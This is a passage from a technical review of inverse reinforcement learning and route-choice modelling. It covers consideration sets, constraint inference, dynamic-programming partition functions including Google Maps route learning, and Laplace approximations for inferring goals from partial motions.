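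| Method | Effect of $1 on utility | Effect of $1 on attention |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark that uses the true sets | −0.173 | 0.150 |
| Logit that assumes all ten products | −0.054 | n/a |
| Consideration model, maximum likelihood | −0.196 | 0.137 |
| Consideration model, fitted to the asymmetries | −0.157 | 0.133 |

The logit model in which students considered all ten products underestimated their price sensitivity by more than two-thirds. Students bought expensive products more often because those products appeared more often, but the model fit these purchases with a low sensitivity to price. The estimates from both consideration models were much closer to the true value.

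This is a favourable test, because the experimenters generated the sets with the same formula they later fitted. The method detects inattention only if the inattention varies with the options' attributes. For example, someone who misses A 70% of the time, whatever its price, produces symmetric demand. The method also assumes that unobserved influences on attention are unrelated to unobserved influences on reward.

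### Which options come to mind

Psychological experiments cast doubt on that last assumption. *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments on which options people think of and how they choose among them. In the first, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, needed a lot of chewing or contained seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner and then listed every food that had come to mind.

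Of the foods on these lists, 66% scored above the midpoint of the scale for how much the person liked them in general, but only 49% did for how well they suited the restrictions. Of the foods people chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability. Among the foods that had come to mind, general liking had no clear effect on which they chose.

In another experiment, which controlled the values directly, participants learned arbitrary point values for the months of the year and then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Months with high values came to mind more often, although the values no longer mattered. The effect was modest. In the fitted model, the month worth 12 points had about 40% higher odds of coming to mind than the month worth 1. Once a month had come to mind, its old value had no detectable effect on whether participants chose it.

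People still tended to think of generally good options when they were looking for bad ones. In one group, participants had to name the dinner they would least want, while those in another looked for the best dinner. Participants in the first group were over six times as likely to think of a food they liked as those in the second were to think of one they disliked.

If general liking affects attention, a researcher who cannot observe people's tastes will attribute some of its effects to reward. A learner might do better by assuming that the person was more likely to consider options that had worked well for them in the past. But these participants reported their thoughts from memory, and they chose meals and words instead of movements, so the results are only indirect evidence about demonstrations.

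### Plans that a limited search would find

In a task with many steps, the alternatives also depend on how far ahead the person plans. The replanning model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaces a fixed choice set with a search procedure:

1. The simulated person draws a random search budget, which averages 38 states with the settings in the main tests.
2. The search explores one state after another. It selects each with probability proportional to exp(−f/τ), where f is the cost of getting there plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and τ controls the noise.
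3. When the budget runs out, the person follows the path to the last state selected, even if it falls short of the goal. They search again at the end of this path or when something unexpected happens.

The alternatives are the partial plans that such a search could return, so they vary with the goal, the current state and the budget. The learner simulates several planners for each possible goal and gives more weight to those whose plans match what the person does, without listing the alternatives or summing over complete trajectories.

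Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with two versions of a Boltzmann model with softmax choices at each step. Both versions need Q-values for every goal. One computed them from randomly sampled states, and the other concentrated on the states in the observed trajectories, which a learner watching in real time could not know in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal highest three-quarters of the way through an attempt.

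| Task | Possible goals | Replanning | Boltzmann, random states | Boltzmann, observed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Gem puzzle | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Stacking blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

With random states, the Boltzmann model did no better than guessing in the gem and server tasks, because its Q-values had not converged. With observed states, it ranked the true goal first more often than the replanning model did in every task, although it gave that goal a lower probability in three of the four. The test also favoured the replanning model, because that model had generated all the suboptimal attempts with the same settings that the learner assumed.

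The replanning method's clearest advantage in these tests is speed. In the gem puzzle, it took an average of 0.9 seconds per step, compared with 7 seconds for the Boltzmann model with observed states and 154 seconds with random ones. But it needs a reasonable model of how the person searches. When the simulated people gave up searching much sooner than the learner assumed, the method's accuracy in the gem puzzle fell from 73% to 53%. It also chooses among a short list of goals and does not estimate reward weights.

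### Inferring constraints when the reward is known

Constraint inference starts from a known reward and estimates which trajectories were unavailable or forbidden. Scobee and Sastry (2019) apply the trajectory-level Boltzmann model to this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Let F be the total probability that the model gives to the trajectories a constraint would rule out. Removing them has the opposite effect to adding options: Z shrinks to Z(1 − F), which multiplies the likelihood of each demonstration that obeys the constraint by 1/(1 − F). For N demonstrations, the factor is

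1 / (1 − F)ᴺ

With F = 0.2 and ten demonstrations, this is 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3. If any demonstration violates the constraint, the likelihood is zero, so the most likely constraint is the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out a demonstration.

The factor of 9.3 is weaker evidence than it may seem. Without the constraint, ten independent demonstrations would all avoid those trajectories about 11% of the time (1 in 9.3), so a learner that tests many possible constraints will find some that fit by luck. If it could forbid any combination of states and actions, it would forbid everything that nobody had demonstrated.

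Scobee and Sastry therefore consider constraints on one state, action or feature at a time. Their algorithm calculates what proportion of trajectories would violate each candidate constraint at least once. It adds the constraint that rules out the most probability, recalculates the proportions and repeats. This greedy search may miss the best combination, but the set it finds always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

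The algorithm stops when another constraint would bring the model's predictions only slightly closer to the demonstrations, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each constraint reduces this divergence by −log(1 − F), where F is the probability the model gave the forbidden trajectories before the constraint was added. With the paper's threshold of 0.1, the algorithm therefore accepts any constraint with F above 9.5%. The threshold is the same for any number of demonstrations, even though more demonstrations that avoid the forbidden trajectories are stronger evidence for the constraint. When F = 0.1, ten demonstrations would all avoid those trajectories by chance 35% of the time, but a hundred would almost never do so.

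Their simulations on a 9×9 grid fit this calculation, in that the algorithm inferred fewer false constraints when it had more demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, it correctly found constraints on a feature, an action and states, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban.

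Later work extends the method to more realistic environments. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) uses maximum causal entropy to handle actions with uncertain outcomes. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) approximates continuous systems, such as a pendulum, with a finite set of states. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also builds on Scobee and Sastry's likelihood. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) instead trains a classifier to distinguish the states an expert visits from those a reward-maximising policy visits, and uses the classifier as the constraint.

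In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) generate trajectories that are close to a demonstration but have a higher reward. They assume the expert would have taken these trajectories if nothing had prevented it, so they treat them as evidence of a constraint. Jonnavittula and Losey instead treat the alternatives they generate as available. In simulated robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues' method learned safer behaviour than existing methods that work from recorded data. With a human demonstrator, though, a shortcut the person overlooked would look like one that was blocked.

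### Inferring the reward and the constraints together

When the reward is unknown, a forbidden state is hard to distinguish from an unpleasant one. In a Boltzmann model, a large enough penalty on a state has almost the same effect as removing every trajectory that passes through it. If the reward can take any value in any state, no number of demonstrations in the same environment will show which explanation is right. A method that estimates both the reward and the constraints therefore has to restrict the reward, for example to a few feature weights, and use constraints to explain the behaviour that the restricted reward can't.

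Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) do this for several experts with different preferences in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. Their algorithm repeatedly groups the demonstrations, estimates reward weights for each group and adds constraints that all the groups share. They tested it on a 6×6 grid with ten trajectories from a simulated expert who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks. Neither could enter the water. The algorithm identified the water as forbidden but also ruled out several ordinary cells that neither expert had visited.

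Scobee and Sastry come closest to recovering both a reward and a choice set from human demonstrations. They first used recordings of people walking through an empty space to learn a reward based on distance. They then held this reward fixed and used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the same space to infer which cells were blocked. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle of the space but didn't mark every blocked cell. The cells it did mark made the others unlikely to be visited. It also wrongly marked three free cells.

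The two stages make the problem solvable because the learner knows the choice set in the first stage and the reward in the second. A robot could use this design by asking for demonstrations before and after someone adds an obstacle. But demonstrators have limitations even without the obstacle. If a person can't tilt a cup precisely or never thinks of a better route, the same options are missing in both stages, and the learner may mistake their absence for a preference.

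## Computing the partition function exactly

A learner has to sum over whatever choice set it assumes. Listing every trajectory is infeasible for long tasks, because b actions at each of T steps give bᵀ action sequences. But trajectories that reach the same state at the same step have the same possible continuations, so dynamic programming sums over those continuations once and reuses the result.

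### The backward and forward passes

Let z(s) be the sum of exp(β × reward) over all trajectories from state s to the end of the task. The partition function Z is z at the starting state. The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues computes z backwards from the destination, converts it into action probabilities, and works forwards to find how often trajectories drawn from the model visit each state.

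Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, provide a network that is small enough to check by hand. A driver goes from junction 1 to junction 4. The only feature is length, with a weight θ of −1, and β = 1. The backward pass starts with z(4) = 1 because the trip ends there. At every other junction, each road contributes exp(−length) times the z at its far end:

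z(3) = e^−1.5 = 0.2231

z(2) = e⁻² + e^−1.5 × z(3) = 0.1851

z(1) = e⁻² + e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹ × z(2) = 0.2059

There are four routes, with lengths 2, 3, 4 and 6, and adding their weights directly gives the same total, e⁻² + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶ = 0.2059.

The probability that a driver at a junction takes a given road is that road's contribution divided by the junction's z. The forward pass starts with one driver at junction 1 and multiplies by these probabilities at each junction to get the expected number of times a trip uses each road.

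| Road | Length | Contribution to z | Probability at the junction | Expected uses per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, direct | 2 | 0.1353 | 65.7% | 0.657 |
| 1 to 4, long way | 6 | 0.0025 | 1.2% | 0.012 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.0681 | 33.1% | 0.331 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 0.1353 | 73.1% | 0.242 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.5 | 0.0498 | 26.9% | 0.089 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.5 | 0.2231 | 100% | 0.089 |

Multiplying the expected uses by the lengths and summing the products gives an expected trip length of 2.47. If the driver took the trip through junction 2, which has length 3, the gradient is 3 − 2.47 = 0.53. The learner therefore raises θ from −1 towards zero, because the driver seems to mind distance less than the model assumed.

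Each pass needs about one multiplication per permitted move between road segments per step. The Pittsburgh road network has about 900,000 such moves, so a pass with a limit of 400 steps would take about 360 million multiplications, which is routine for a computer. But z depends on the destination, so the learner has to repeat both passes for every destination in the data, and again each time θ changes. When actions have random results, each can lead to many states, and a step can take up to |S|² × |A| multiplications for |S| states and |A| actions.

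The values of z can also become extremely small. A route with a total cost of 1,000 contributes e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too small for standard floating-point arithmetic. Implementations therefore usually store log z.

### Random outcomes and trajectories of different lengths

Snoswell, Singh and Ye show in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the published algorithm does not compute the model's exact gradient when outcomes depend on chance. Its forward pass uses the environment's true transition probabilities, but the path approximation behind the model gives extra weight to high-reward outcomes. For example, suppose every action leads with equal chance to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0. The forward pass visits the better state 50% of the time, but the path approximation implies e / (e + 1), or about 73%.

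The exact algorithm from Snoswell and colleagues reproduces the model's excessive optimism about gambles, but it learned better rewards than two published versions of the original in a test on FrozenLake, a 4×4 grid of slippery ice. They measured how much value an agent would lose by planning with the learned reward, summed over all states. With 50 demonstrations, the average loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, compared with 634 and 597 for the two versions of the original.

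The demonstrator in this test acted optimally but reached the goal in only about 82% of attempts. When Snoswell and colleagues kept only the successful attempts, the exact algorithm's error fell to zero. This fits the theory, since a model that treats bad luck as a choice should be less accurate when failed attempts are included. They did not compare their algorithm with maximum causal entropy, which avoids this problem.

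Their second correction handles demonstrations of different lengths. The new algorithm sums over all trajectories of up to L steps, where L is the length of the longest demonstration. A basic version needs a separate backward pass for each length, so its running time grows with L². Snoswell and colleagues instead add an extra state with zero reward, where finished trajectories stay until step L. All trajectories then have the same length, so one backward pass is enough. This made learning about 10 times as fast on a 4×4 grid and 100 times as fast on an 8×8 grid. However, the choice set now depends on the data, because one unusually long demonstration adds longer alternatives for all the others.

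Snoswell and colleagues also trained the model on 13,551 taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments, in about eight hours. It predicted routes better than a rule that always picks the shortest path, while the original algorithm and a model with random weights both did far worse than that rule. The original algorithm's result is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh results, where the trajectory-level model beat a similar rule based on travel time. Random outcomes can't explain the difference, because both road networks are deterministic. The cause may be how the implementation handled the ends of trips.

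### When loops make the sum infinite

Without a limit on the number of steps, a network with loops has infinitely many routes. The learner can still sum over them by solving a system of linear equations:

z = Mz + b, so z = (I − M)⁻¹b = b + Mb + M²b + …

The entry of M for a move from state s to state s′ is exp(β × reward of the move), or zero if the move is impossible. The vector b is 1 at the destination and 0 elsewhere, and the destination's row of M is zero. In each term Mⁿb, the entry for s is the sum of exp(β × total reward) over all routes from s to the destination with exactly n steps.

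Zimmermann and Frejinger add a road of length 1 from junction 3 back to junction 1. A driver can then go round the loop 1–2–3–1 any number of times. Each lap adds 3.5 to a route's length, which multiplies its weight by e^−3.5 = 0.030. The partition function therefore rises from 0.2059 to 0.2059 / (1 − 0.030) = 0.2123, and routes with at least one lap have a total probability of 3% under the model.

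The infinite sum converges if the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. In the long run, each extra step multiplies the total weight of the routes by this radius. When rewards are negative, longer routes each have less weight, but their number can grow faster than their weights shrink.

For example, suppose a person can either leave a state or take one of three loops that return to it, and each loop costs 1. With β = 1, each extra loop triples the number of routes and multiplies each route's weight by e⁻¹. The total weight of routes with a given number of loops therefore grows by a factor of 3e⁻¹ ≈ 1.10 with each extra loop, so Z is infinite even though every reward is negative. A linear solver would still return a value for Z, but a negative one, which is impossible for a sum of positive terms. If each loop costs 1.2, the factor is about 0.90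 and Z is finite, but the model predicts that the person will take an average of 9.4 pointless loops before leaving.

The sum is more likely to diverge if the demonstrator is noisy. When each loop has a reward of −1, Z is finite only if β is above log 3 ≈ 1.10.

Ziebart and colleagues noted that Z can diverge in this way, but that the best-fitting weights always avoid this if every demonstration reaches its destination. However, a learner may try weights that make Z infinite before it finds the best ones. *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (Oyama, 2022) explains that researchers often try to prevent this by using only features that people dislike, such as travel time, and adding a large penalty for U-turns. This doesn't guarantee convergence and makes it harder to learn what people like about a route.

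Oyama instead limits the number of steps and removes states from which the traveller could no longer reach the destination in the steps remaining, so the backward pass always ends. In simulations, this method recovered the true weights from any starting point. On real pedestrian data, it showed a preference for streets with greenery, while the unlimited model ran into numerical problems. The limited model also predicted routes better, because it excluded long detours and routes with many loops.

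But the limit is also an assumption about the choice set, and it can strongly affect the predictions. In the three-loop example with a cost of 1, the average number of loops is 6.0 with a limit of 10 and 13.4 with a limit of 20.

Discounting normally guarantees that the soft Bellman equation has a solution, but Pitis shows that this guarantee fails if some actions amplify future value, as an investment might. In his example, a safe action has reward 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a risky one has reward −25 and a discount factor of 2. Both actions return to the same state. The best policy always takes the safe action, which gives the state a value of 20.

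A softmax policy sometimes takes the risky action too. At β = 0.6, this raises the soft value only slightly, to 20.2. But below β = (1/5) log(27/4) ≈ 0.38, the equation has no finite solution because the risky action has too much influence. Pitis proves that a unique solution exists for every positive β if the weight of the distant future goes to zero under every policy. His example fails this condition because an agent who always took the risky action would double the weight of the future at every step.

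### Recursive logit in transport research

Transport researchers developed the same model independently, and it is known in their field as recursive logit. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, start with a traveller who chooses one road at a time and show that the result is equivalent to a multinomial logit over infinitely many routes. They solve the linear system directly, while Ziebart and colleagues approximate the solution with a fixed number of backward steps. Fosgerau and colleagues applied the model to a network with more than 7,000 links. To correct for overlapping routes, they also added a version of the path-size term that can be summed link by link.

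Earlier route-choice models usually required the researcher to generate a list of plausible routes. To test how much this list matters, Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated travellers on a network with 15 routes, setting the true weight on travel time to −2.

| Assumed choice set | Estimate if travellers consider all 15 routes | Estimate if they consider only 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 routes | 3.35 | 3.00 |
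| 8 routes | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 12 routes | −2.06 | −1.94 |
| All 15 routes | −2.15 | −2.04 |
| Recursive logit | −2.15 | −2.04 |

With the two smallest sets, the estimation algorithm did not converge, and the estimates have the wrong sign, as if travellers preferred longer trips. When a traveller took a route outside the assumed set, the researchers added it for that observation only. These slower routes were therefore chosen every time they were available in the data, which made them seem more attractive than they were.

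The three extra routes hardly affect Z because they are so slow that their combined probability is only about 0.3% under the true weights. The right-hand column is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to include routes people never consider. Including attractive routes that travellers don't know about could cause much larger errors.

Recursive logit is also faster to estimate than models that allow for correlated routes. On a cycling network with 42,384 links, Zimmermann and Frejinger report that estimation took one hour for recursive logit and 336 hours for nested recursive logit, whose equations are nonlinear.

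### Route learning in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from Google Maps trips on a road network with 200 million states. They first considered a much simpler design that would learn to rank the five or so routes Google Maps already suggests, but rejected it because the route a person took was often not on the list.

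To make the full problem manageable, they divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also simplified the graph by merging each road segment that has only one exit into the next segment, and by splitting junctions that have many exits. In tests, these two changes to the graph made training 2.7 times as fast and hardly affected accuracy.

Their main algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, also shortens the most computationally demanding part of the planning. It first finds the best route from every state to the destination with a standard shortest-path algorithm. It then applies the soft Bellman equation for only H steps, so choices are softmax for the first H steps and follow the best route after that. With H = 1, this is the action-level model of Ramachandran and Amir, and with unlimited H it is the trajectory-level model. In the four-junction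 network without the loop, H = 1 gives the short direct road a probability of 72%, and H = 2 already gives the exact 66%.

With H = 10, training was 70% faster than with the trajectory-level model, and the routes were slightly more accurate. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many options for the next part of a trip but only roughly plan the rest. A finite H also prevents the sum from diverging. With unlimited H, they saw training errors jump when rewards came close to zero, and they proved that the loss becomes infinite when the spectral radius for the states other than the destination exceeds one.

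The final model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It exactly matched the driver's route on 49.6% of trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for an existing method based on travel time and hand-tuned penalties. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested only in selected cities, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

Less than half of this gain came from the new algorithm. The next table compares planning horizons in nine metropolitan areas, all with the same kind of reward model.

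| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Margin-based method, no softmax choices | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Action-level model (H = 1) | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Receding Horizon Inverse Planning | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Trajectory-level model (unlimited H) | 50.1% | 54.9% |

The new algorithm beat the next-best method by only about 0.2 percentage points for both cars (p = 0.051) and two-wheelers (p = 0.122). The reward model mattered more, since the same algorithm matched only 45.5% of car trips with a simple linear reward.

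These results also compare action-level and trajectory-level models on a much larger scale than the Pittsburgh data do. The trajectory-level model was 0.2 points better for cars and 0.6 points worse for two-wheelers, so neither model has a clear advantage in predicting routes.

The full reward model has a separate parameter for every road segment, which lets it compensate for errors in the map. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open to cars when posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative reward for that segment. This improved the suggested routes, but it would be wrong to read the reward as a driver preference. Drivers avoided the road because they couldn't use it.

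### Limits of exact computation

Even on road networks, exact methods scale poorly. Barnes and colleagues found that solving the forward-pass equations directly was faster only on graphs with up to about 10,000 states. A more advanced eigenvalue method produced invalid negative values far from the destination, where z is tiny. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) still lists having to solve a separate problem for each destination as a main limitation, and suggests learning approximations shared across several destinations.

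The recursion also requires the reward to be a sum of per-step rewards. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that most route-choice models still use simple linear rewards of this kind. If a cyclist's dislike of a hill depends on how many hills came before, the state has to include that count, which multiplies the number of states. The LESS model of Bobu and colleagues is even harder to compute this way because it compares the features of whole trajectories.

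Finally, the learner must know where each action leads and be able to list the states. A road map provides both, but a robot arm moves through a continuous space. Dividing each of seven joint angles into just ten values gives 10⁷ positions. If the task also depends on how fast each joint is moving, ten speeds per joint raise the total to 10¹⁴ states, 500,000 times as many as in the Google Maps network.

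## Approximating the sum around one trajectory

A robot arm has too many states for dynamic programming, but most of its possible motions are so inefficient that they add almost nothing to Z. If the reward changes smoothly and one trajectory is clearly better than the rest, nearly all of Z comes from small variations on that trajectory. The Laplace approximation estimates their total contribution from the slope and curvature of the reward at a single trajectory.

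Let the vector u contain every action in a trajectory, d numbers in all. For 100 steps of a seven-joint arm, d is 700. In a deterministic environment, u also fixes the states, so the total reward is a function r(u). Let g be its gradient and A the negative of its matrix of second derivatives. With β = 1, a nearby trajectory ũ has a reward of about

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀ(ũ − u) − ½(ũ − u)ᵀA(ũ − u)

If the reward curves downwards in every direction, the exponential of this expression is a Gaussian bump, whose integral has a standard formula:

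log Z ≈ r(u) + ½gᵀA⁻¹g + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log |A|

The first two terms estimate the reward at the top of the nearest peak. The other two depend on the peak's width. Strong curvature makes the peak narrow, so fewer alternatives are nearly as good as the best one. The formula is exact when r is quadratic in the actions.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose a person takes a single step towards a distant goal. A step that is x radians off course makes progress proportional to cos x, so let the reward be θ cos x. At x = 0, the reward is θ, the gradient is zero and A = θ, which gives Z ≈ e^θ √(2π/θ). The approximation is 14% below the exact integral at θ = 1 but 1% below it at θ = 10, because a stronger preference concentrates the choices near the peak.

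### Expanding around the demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, expand around the demonstration itself. Its reward then cancels, which leaves

log P(u) ≈ −½gᵀA⁻¹g + ½ log |A| − (d/2) log 2π

The first term estimates, from the slope and curvature, how much reward the person missed by not being exactly on the nearest peak. The second term is larger when the peak is sharper. A reward function therefore fits well if it puts the demonstration near the top of a sharp peak. Multiplying all the weights by ten sharpens the peak, but it also multiplies the reward missed at any distance from the top by ten.

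If the person steps 0.5 radians (29°) off course, the approximate log-likelihood is −0.131θ + ½ log θ plus a constant. It is highest at θ ≈ 3.8, compared with 4.4 for the exact likelihood.

The approximation shrinks the choice set to small variations on the demonstrated path. Levine and Koltun interpret this as modeling a person who fine-tunes their actions without planning the whole route. Their example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is longer than necessary. A learner that sums over all routes would try to fit a reward that explains why the driver passed up the shorter one. With the local approximation, the shorter route has no effect on the inferred reward. This is an advantage if the driver never thought of that route, but, as Levine and Koltun acknowledge, it loses evidence if the driver knew about the route and rejected it.

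The formula fails when the reward curves upwards around the demonstration. For example, a step 2 radians off course moves away from the goal, where cos x curves upwards, so A is negative for every positive θ and its logarithm is undefined. Levine and Koltun avoid this by adding an artificial feature that curves downwards in every direction. They double its weight until the formula works for all the demonstrations, then gradually reduce it to zero while they optimise the real weights.

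Computing A⁻¹g directly takes time proportional to the cube of the trajectory's length. Levine and Koltun reduce this to linear time by linearising the dynamics, treating each state near the demonstration as a linear function of the previous state and the latest action. Because the reward at each step depends only on that step's state and action, two passes along the trajectory are then enough. In their tests, the full calculation gave similar results.

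### Tests of the local approximation

In one simulation, a point moved across a plane where the reward had a central peak surrounded by four pits. Levine and Koltun generated some of the demonstrations by starting with random actions and improving them until no small change helped, which often produced a poor route. They then planned the best paths under each learned reward from 32 new starting points and measured how much true reward those paths lost. Their method learned the correct behaviour from these demonstrations, but the trajectory-level model on a grid did not, however many demonstrations it received.

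This comparison favours the local method, because the simulated demonstrators optimised locally, as the method assumes. The grid also introduced rounding errors. The local method's advantage in scale is clearer. On a simulated robot arm, the grid became infeasible with more than two joints, while the local method handled more joints with little loss of accuracy.

Levine and Koltun also learned three driving styles from 13-second demonstrations that people gave in a driving simulator. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, close to the human's 158.2. The learned tailgater matched the human less closely. It averaged 97.5 km/h, compared with the human's 115.3, and spent no time close in front of another car, compared with the human's 7 seconds. Nobody knew the drivers' true rewards, so this test could only compare behaviour.

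The method needs features with usable derivatives. For example, a penalty that switches on abruptly when a cup touches the table has zero slope before contact, so the approximation cannot account for it when computed around a path that stays clear of the table.

### Keeping only the most probable trajectory

Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) use a simpler approximation in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*. They replace the expected features in the gradient with those of the most probable trajectory ξ\*, which an ordinary trajectory optimiser can find:

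∇ log P(ξ | θ) ≈ Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ\*)

This amounts to replacing log Z with the reward of ξ\*, so the demonstration is compared with only one trajectory. It also drops the curvature term, which carries the information about how many other trajectories are nearly as good as ξ\*.

In the one-step example, the most probable step is straight ahead for any positive θ. The gradient therefore stays at cos 0.5 − 1 = −0.12 as θ shrinks, so the learner lowers θ until it reaches zero.

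| Approximation to Z | Inferred θ after a step 0.5 radians off course |
|---|---|
| Exact integral | 4.4 |
| Laplace, around the best step | 4.1 |
| Laplace, around the demonstration | 3.8 |
| Most probable step only | 0 |

The approximation works better when features trade off against each other. For example, a driver who cares more about comfort than about time accelerates more gently, so the best trajectory changes with the ratio of the two weights. The learner can look for a ratio that reproduces the demonstrated features. But it cannot learn the overall scale of the weights, because doubling all of them leaves ξ\* unchanged.

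### Inferring a goal from part of a motion

A robot that helps someone reach for an object has to guess which object they want before the motion is complete. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) studies this problem for people who operate a robot arm remotely. The robot predicts the user's goal and combines its own motion with the user's commands. Dragan and Srinivasa tested the assumptions behind the prediction on data from users operating an arm.

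Suppose the hand has moved from S to Q along a path ξ. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of this partial path for a person with goal G is

P(ξ | G) = exp(r(ξ)) × Z(Q→G) / Z(S→G)

Z(Q→G) sums over all the ways to continue from Q to the goal G, and Z(S→G) sums over all the ways to reach G from the start S. The second sum corrects for differences between goals. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) explains that a demonstration is evidence for a goal if its reward is higher than is typical for that goal. The paper describes this second sum as too difficult to estimate and instead trains a model to infer the goal.

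Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, derive a much simpler formula with Laplace's method. They had introduced the derivation in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* in 2012, independently of Levine and Koltun. If the reward is approximately quadratic, the curvature is the same for every goal and cancels. Let V_G(q) be the reward of the best path from q to G. Then

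P(G | ξ) ∝ P(G) × exp(r(ξ) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S))

The exponent is minus the reward lost so far, which is zero if the observed motion lies on a best path to G. Suppose two cups stand 40 cm apart, and a hand starts 40 cm in front of the midpoint between them. The hand moves halfway to the right-hand cup. Going to the left-hand cup from there would make the whole path 13.7 cm longer than the direct path from the start. If each centimetre reduces the reward by 0.1 and the cups are equally likely beforehand, the right-hand cup now has a probability of 80%.

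Dragan and Srinivasa also used the formula in reverse, to plan robot motions that make the robot's goal obvious. They recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving point, a two-armed robot and a human. Viewers identified the goal sooner and more reliably when the motion was designed to be clear (a mean score of 6.75 against 5.73, p = 0.019).

The assumed reward, which favoured straight hand motions, was less successful. People expected such motions from the point and the human, but not from the robot. In a follow-up, five people gave five different accounts of how the robot would move. Computing the partition function exactly would not correct this mismatch between the reward and people's expectations.

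### Two people who react to each other

The expansion also works for interactions such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. *Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) extends Levine and Koltun's method to two agents with separate rewards. Neither agent knows the other's next action, so each treats it as random. With quadratic rewards and linear dynamics, both agents' choices have Gaussian distributions, and one backward pass through the task computes both.

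Earlier research on self-driving cars had applied the single-agent method to real traffic by treating other road users as moving obstacles that don't react. Muench and colleagues tested this simplification on 2,000 simulated interactions. The single-agent method underestimated every weight by 22% to 39%. Because the errors differed between features, its estimates of the features' relative importance were also wrong. The two-agent method recovered the correct weights.

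That test used quadratic rewards and linear motion, for which the expansion is exact, so it does not measure the error of the Laplace approximation. In a simulated zebra crossing with a more complicated reward for the car, the two-agent method predicted too little variation in the car's motion. It also sometimes settled on a path that small changes could not improve but larger ones could.

### Two good routes round an obstacle

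Suppose a person can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the two routes are equally good, and the person goes left. An expansion around the left-hand route leaves out the right-hand one, so it includes only half of Z and makes the approximate likelihood twice what it should be. If the routes are equally good under every candidate reward, this factor of two is the same for every reward and does not affect what the learner infers.

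More generally, let K(θ) be the true Z divided by the part that comes from variations on the demonstrated route. K is the effective number of good routes. The approximate log-likelihood is too high by log K(θ), so the error biases the inferred reward only if K changes with θ.

For example, suppose two routes are equal except that the right-hand one crosses a rug, which carries a penalty of θ. Then K = 1 + e^−θ, and the person goes left with probability 1/K. This is 50% if they don't mind the rug (θ = 0) and 88% at θ = 2, so going left is evidence that they dislike it. But no small variation on the left-hand path touches the rug, so the approximate likelihood is the same for every θ and the learner infers nothing about θ.

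The bias can also favour one reward over another. People who hardly mind a puddle have one good route, straight through it, while people who hate getting wet have two, one on each side. The approximation doubles the likelihood of a strong dislike but not of a weak one. With ten demonstrations, it inflates the odds in favour of the strong dislike by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Goal inference has the same problem. Suppose a person heading for goal A can go left or right equally well, while a person heading for goal B has to go left. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, someone who sets off to the left is twice as likely to be heading for B as for A. The formula that uses only the best path for each goal still gives A and B 50% each.

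*Bayesian Inverse Motion Planning for Online Goal Inference in Continuous Domains* (Zhi-Xuan, Kondic and colleagues, 2023) compares this kind of formula with a method that samples many possible trajectories. The comparison used 45 trajectories in five two-dimensional scenes with obstacles and three possible goals. Where several routes to a goal were plausible, the trajectories took different ones. The Brier score below measures the error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Assigning each goal a probability of one third would score 0.67.

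| Share of the trajectory observed | Probability of the true goal, Laplace | Probability of the true goal, sampling | Brier score, Laplace | Brier score, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 60% | 53% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| One quarter | 61% | 61% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| One third | 73% | 70% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One half | 85% | 79% | 0.25 | 0.33 |

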